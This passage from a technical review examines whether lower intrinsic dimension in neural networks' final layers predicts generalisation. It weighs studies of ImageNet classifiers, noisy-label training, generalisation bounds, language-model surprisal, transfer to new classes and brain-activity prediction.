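| Qwen3-0.6B, time series, language-trained start | Same | Early layers down, middle layers up | Down |
| TabPFN-3, tables | Components for 90% of the variance | Training produces a rise from layer to layer | Training produces a fall from layer to layer |

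## Does a lower final dimension mean better generalisation?

A network generalises well if it does well on inputs it wasn't trained on. These may come from the original task, such as new photographs from the same classes, or from a different task that uses the same representation. Several studies link a low nearest-neighbour dimension in the last layers to better accuracy on the original task, but linear measures sometimes give the opposite result. Strong compression can make a representation less useful for new classes. Studies that compare representations with brain activity have found conflicting results.

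### Fourteen ImageNet classifiers

The best-known evidence comes from Ansuini and colleagues, who compared the TwoNN estimate for the last hidden layer with the top-5 error, the share of test images whose correct class is not among the network's five highest-scoring ones. The estimates ranged from about 12 in ResNet-152 to about 25 in AlexNet, and networks with lower estimates made fewer errors. The correlation was 0.94 across all 14 networks and 0.99 across the five ResNets. Because the estimates came from training images, Ansuini and colleagues suggest using the dimension to judge a network without a separate test set.

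If the 14 networks were independent, a 95 per cent confidence interval for the correlation would run from 0.82 to 0.98, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But the networks come from only three families, and the members of a family differ mainly in depth. Deeper ResNets are more accurate, so any property that changes steadily with depth will correlate strongly with accuracy, even if it doesn't affect accuracy. All the networks also learned the same classes, so we can't tell what dimension would be best for another dataset.

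The estimate may also partly reflect how tightly a network groups images of the same class, because the sample had only about two images per class.

Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization in AI Models*, studied pretrained vision models with different architectures and training methods. They estimated the dimension of the models' representations of photographs from a brain-imaging dataset, using the Levina–Bickel estimator, mainly with 100 neighbours. Models with a lower estimated dimension again did better on ImageNet, though the correlation weakened as the neighbourhoods grew.

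This suggests that the link extends beyond a few families of convolutional networks. However, Yu and colleagues also found that larger models and more training data lowered the local dimension. Both usually improve accuracy, so they could produce the correlation even if a lower dimension does not itself improve accuracy.

### Fitting wrong labels

Comparing a network with itself at different points in training avoids differences between architectures. *Dimensionality-driven learning with noisy labels* (Xingjun Ma and colleagues, 2018) made this comparison. According to *Is the Last Layer Sufficient for Uncertainty Quantification?* (2026), the 2018 paper found that the final layer's dimension fell steadily with correct labels while test accuracy rose. When some labels were wrong, the dimension fell and then rose as the network overfitted, while test accuracy rose and then fell.

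A likely reason is that the network first learns what most images of a class have in common, then memorises the exceptions. To memorise them, it has to separate images that look alike, and this separation also raised the dimension when Ansuini and colleagues shuffled all the labels.

A rising dimension could therefore help detect memorisation without a test set, but it is not a reliable sign. Ansuini and colleagues saw the dimension rise slowly in a VGG-16 that did not overfit substantially.

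### Why fewer dimensions might help

Recanatesi and colleagues argued in 2019 that low-dimensional representations help networks generalise, but did not demonstrate it. They wrote that, to the best of their knowledge, formal theoretical links "have not been explicitly established".

One argument that a lower final dimension improves generalisation is based on the number of training examples required. Covering a cube with ten points along each direction takes 1,000 points in three dimensions and 10 billion in ten. Learning the weights applied to a low-dimensional representation should therefore take fewer training images.

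This works best if the representation is fixed before those weights learn. In an ordinary classifier, the same images train both the representation and the weights, so the network can give its training images a compact arrangement that new images don't share. This happened in the ResNet-18 whose classes collapsed only on the training images. Accuracy also didn't follow dimension closely in their own width experiment, where wider layers improved accuracy but hardly changed the dimension.

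Compression can also go too far. A layer that maps every image to the same point has the lowest possible dimension but is useless for classification.

### Fifty-two classifiers

In a February 2026 study, Yadav found that more accurate ImageNet classifiers tended to have a higher final dimension. The study covered 52 pretrained networks from 13 families, with 1.2 to 306 million parameters and accuracies from 58.1 to 85.8 per cent. Yadav measured dimension by the participation ratio, computed from 2,000 images, and its correlation with accuracy was 0.50 in the final representation.

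Yadav also defined total compression as

$$C = \ln\frac{D_{\text{last}}}{D_{\text{first}}},$$

where $D_{\text{first}}$ and $D_{\text{last}}$ are the participation ratios of the first and last measured layers. A fall from 100 to 10 and a fall from 1,000 to 100 both give −2.3. The correlation between $C$ and accuracy was −0.65, so more accurate networks compressed more.

More accurate networks can compress more and still have a higher final dimension if they start from a much higher one. For example, a fall from 40 to 20 gives a $C$ of −0.7, while a fall from 400 to 40 gives −2.3, which is stronger compression even though the final dimension is twice as high.

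To control for size, Yadav used linear regression to predict dimension and accuracy from the logarithm of the number of parameters, then correlated the residuals. The correlations became stronger, at 0.67 for the final dimension and −0.71 for total compression. Size therefore doesn't explain the correlations, but depth might. The number of layers correlated with accuracy at 0.64, almost as strongly as total compression did, and Yadav did not control for depth.

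The relationship reversed in text classifiers. Yadav fine-tuned eight language models to classify sentiment as positive or negative, and the more accurate ones had a lower final dimension, with a correlation of −0.96. The correlation was −0.94 for four models that judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

The number of classes may explain the reversal. After neural collapse, the linear dimension of the pooled classes is one less than the number of classes. In three of Yadav's experiments, the most accurate network came closest to this value:

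| Task | Classes minus one | Final dimension, least accurate network | Final dimension, most accurate network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sentiment | 1 | 4.43 | 1.27 |
| Sentence pairs | 2 | 5.21 | 1.89 |
| CIFAR-10 | 9 | 1.9 | 4.2 |

For ImageNet the value is 999, so we would expect better networks to have a higher dimension there too. But this can't be the whole explanation, because three other CIFAR-10 networks had participation ratios between 9.2 and 10.0, close to 9, and were only 86 to 88 per cent accurate.

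Yadav also measured 15 text-generating language models, but not their performance. Total compression correlated (0.69) with the final dimension, which Yadav treats as a sign of quality. The final dimension is part of the formula for total compression, so this correlation is not evidence about generalisation.

### Changing the dimension of a finished network

Yadav used those three CIFAR-10 networks to test whether dimension affects accuracy. One test added noise to the activations of the last hidden layer, which raised the participation ratio. Another kept only the largest principal components, which lowered it. These are the results for a ResNet-18 with an accuracy of 86.84 per cent:

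| Change to the activations | Participation ratio | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 9.8 | 0 |
| Noise of size 0.3 | 55.9 | −0.47 |
| Noise of size 0.5 | 166.6 | −0.93 |
| Only the 16 largest components | 8.8 | −0.02 |
| Only the 9 largest components | 8.1 | −0.05 |
| Only the 8 largest components | 7.4 | −3.02 |

Across the three networks, the change in dimension and the change in accuracy had a correlation of −0.94. Yadav concludes that dimension has a causal effect, but noise also hides information that the network uses, which alone would lower accuracy. If we added variation only in directions that don't affect the output, the dimension would rise and the output would stay the same. In ResNet-18, accuracy fell by less than one point even though the dimension rose 17-fold.

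Removing components hardly improved accuracy, but it showed that nine directions are enough for ten classes, as neural collapse would suggest, and that eight are too few. Neither test shows whether a low dimension during training leads to better weights. Farrell's attempt to train a VGG-11 from a high-dimensional start doesn't settle this either, because classification training quickly removed the extra dimensions.

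### A generalisation bound

A generalisation bound is a mathematical limit on the gap between a network's loss on new data and its loss on the training data. Li and Xu (2026), in *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, derived one for fully connected networks that depends on the representations. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, they summarise it as

$$\text{gap} \lesssim \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{\ell}\left(N_\ell+N_{\ell-1}\right) r_{\ell-1}},$$

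where $n$ is the number of training examples, $N_\ell$ is the number of units in layer $\ell$, and $r_{\ell-1}$ is the effective rank of the activations entering that layer. Here effective rank means the number of directions in which the activity is large enough to matter at a chosen tolerance.

To see where the formula comes from, suppose the activations entering a layer use only $r$ directions. Only the weights' effect on those directions then matters. Describing this effect takes about $r$ numbers for each of the layer's $N_\ell$ units, and specifying the directions takes about $r$ more for each of the $N_{\ell-1}$ units in the layer before. A network that takes fewer numbers to describe is less able to fit chance patterns in the training data.

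With 60,000 examples and 1,000 units on each side of a layer, that layer adds 5.8 to the bound if all 1,000 directions matter and 0.58 if only ten do. The theorem assumes a loss between 0 and 1, so a bound of 5.8 is uninformative.

The formula includes every layer, so a low final dimension alone does not guarantee a small bound. It also uses a linear measure of dimension, and a curved representation can have a high rank even when its intrinsic dimension is low.

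Li and Xu proved a version that needs information about the whole population of inputs as well as the training set. Their version that uses only the training data requires a further condition, roughly that new inputs do not vary strongly in directions where the training data varied little. They say that how to verify this condition is an open problem.

In their experiments, the effective ranks fell during training after a brief early phase. Li and Xu also computed a complexity score, the "Riemannian Dimension", which takes the place of the sum in the formula:

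| Networks | Change in size | Complexity score | Gap between test and training error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fully connected, on handwritten digits | Width of later layers from 64 to 4,096 | From 64 to 48 million | 1.6 to 2.2 points, no clear trend |
| ResNets, on CIFAR-10 | From 20 to 110 layers | From 8.8 to 2.6 million | From 7.5 to 5.8 points |

The bound could thus help explain why larger networks don't necessarily overfit more, although the score followed the measured gap only in the ResNets. However, the bound is far too large to guarantee anything about these networks. Dividing 2.6 million by the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images and taking the square root gives about 7, even without the constants. Older bounds are much larger.

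We can also learn little about the final dimension from the ResNet results. To save memory, Li and Xu projected each layer onto an eighth as many random directions as it had dimensions before measuring its effective rank. The last hidden layer has 64 units, so its effective rank could not exceed 8, and it was 8 in all six networks. The effective rank of the input was 384 in ResNet-20 and 0 in ResNet-110, although the images came from the same dataset. The tolerance depends on the weights of the later layers, so a lower effective rank doesn't necessarily mean that the representation itself has fewer dimensions.

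### Predicting the next word

For language models, accuracy on the training task means how well they predict the next token. Cheng and colleagues measured this by surprisal, which is low when a model gives the actual next token a high probability. They compared surprisal with the GRIDE profiles for all 15 combinations of their five models and three text collections.

Surprisal tended to be lower when the dimension peaked in an earlier layer, with a rank correlation of 0.65 ($p = 0.01$). A higher peak also tended to go with lower surprisal, but this correlation was weaker, at −0.46, and could more easily be due to chance ($p = 0.09$).

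Cheng and colleagues suggest that an early peak leaves more layers for refining the prediction. The 15 points come from only five models, so they are weaker evidence than 15 independent points would be. OPT, whose peak comes much later than the others', may account for much of the correlation. These results also concern the highest dimension in the network, not the final one.

### Learning new classes

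Variation that is useless for one task can be essential for another. A network that only has to tell dogs from cats can discard the differences between breeds, but a later classifier for breeds would need them.

Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues tested this kind of transfer in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* (2026). They trained image classifiers with five types of architecture on datasets such as CIFAR-10, varying the depth, optimiser, learning rate and weight decay. They then used the last hidden layer to classify images from other classes, such as those in CIFAR-100. Networks with nearly the same accuracy on the original classes could differ markedly on the new ones.

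Their measure develops the effective dimension of Cohen and colleagues. For $P$ classes, the number of random directions needed to separate them about half of the time is

$$N_{\text{crit}} = \frac{P D}{\Psi\,(1+R^{-2})},$$

where $D$ is the effective dimension of the classes, $R$ is their effective radius and $\Psi$ is a number between 0 and 1 called the utility. If $R$ is 1 and $\Psi$ is 0.5, two classes need 40 directions when $D$ is 20, but only 20 when $D$ is 10. A lower effective dimension therefore makes the original classes easier to separate.

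A lower dimension also went with worse performance on new classes, as did a lower utility. Both measures predicted that performance much better than accuracy on the original classes did. Chou and colleagues attribute the worse performance to features that have become too specialised.

They then examined 20 architectures for which the software library PyTorch offers two sets of ImageNet weights. The newer weights are more accurate on ImageNet, but the older weights transferred better where they had a higher effective dimension and utility. This comparison holds the architecture fixed, but the two sets of weights come from different training methods, which could affect dimension and transfer separately.

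Research on the tunnel effect also found that the late layers that lose rank become less useful for new data. But compression is not always harmful. Chou and colleagues cite a 2022 result that neural collapse can extend to new classes if the network has trained on enough classes and images.

The pattern is different in language models because dimension peaks earlier in the network. Cheng and colleagues trained simple classifiers on each layer to recognise toxic comments and the sentiment of film reviews. Accuracy levelled off in the layers where dimension peaked and stayed high in later layers. The first layers that transferred well were therefore high-dimensional, but later layers kept the information these tasks needed even as dimension fell.

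*IdEst* (2026) proposes using intrinsic dimension to judge, without labels, how well a self-supervised network's representation will work for later tasks. Such a criterion has to specify how dimension is measured and which kind of task it applies to, because a low dimension can be a good sign for familiar classes but a bad one for new classes.

### Predicting brain activity

To compare a network with a brain, researchers show both the same images and test how well the network's activations predict the brain's responses. Eric Elmoznino and Michael Bonner found in 2024 that models with higher-dimensional representations predicted the visual cortex better. But Yu and colleagues found that models with a lower local dimension were better at predicting the responses of an area of the visual cortex that responds to bodies.

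The two results may be compatible. Elmoznino and Bonner calculated a linear dimension from the eigenvalues, whereas Yu and colleagues used distances between neighbours. A representation can vary in many directions across all images but in only a few among similar ones. Testing both measures on the same models and brain recordings would show whether the choice of measure explains the disagreement.

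Other researchers compare the layers within one model. In *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception*, Bavaresco, Klarić and colleagues (2026) used brain recordings from eight people who had looked at 906 photographs. They gave language models written descriptions of the photographs and used each layer's activations to predict activity in brain areas that respond to faces, bodies and places.

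In the two best models, Qwen3 Embedding and KaLM Embedding, prediction was most accurate just after the last phase of high dimension, around layers 26 to 29 and 31 to 35. But Cheng and Antonello found that the highest-dimensional layers in Pythia tended to be the best at predicting responses to spoken stories.

Bavaresco and colleagues also tested whether photographs that produced similar brain activity to one another produced similar activity in the models. For face and body areas, the match was again best after the high-dimensional phase. For place areas, it was best much later, at layer 31 in Qwen3 and layer 46 in KaLM. The best layer therefore depends on the brain area and the method of comparison. Many properties besides dimension change from layer to layer, so we can't conclude from these results whether a model with a higher dimension would predict the brain better.
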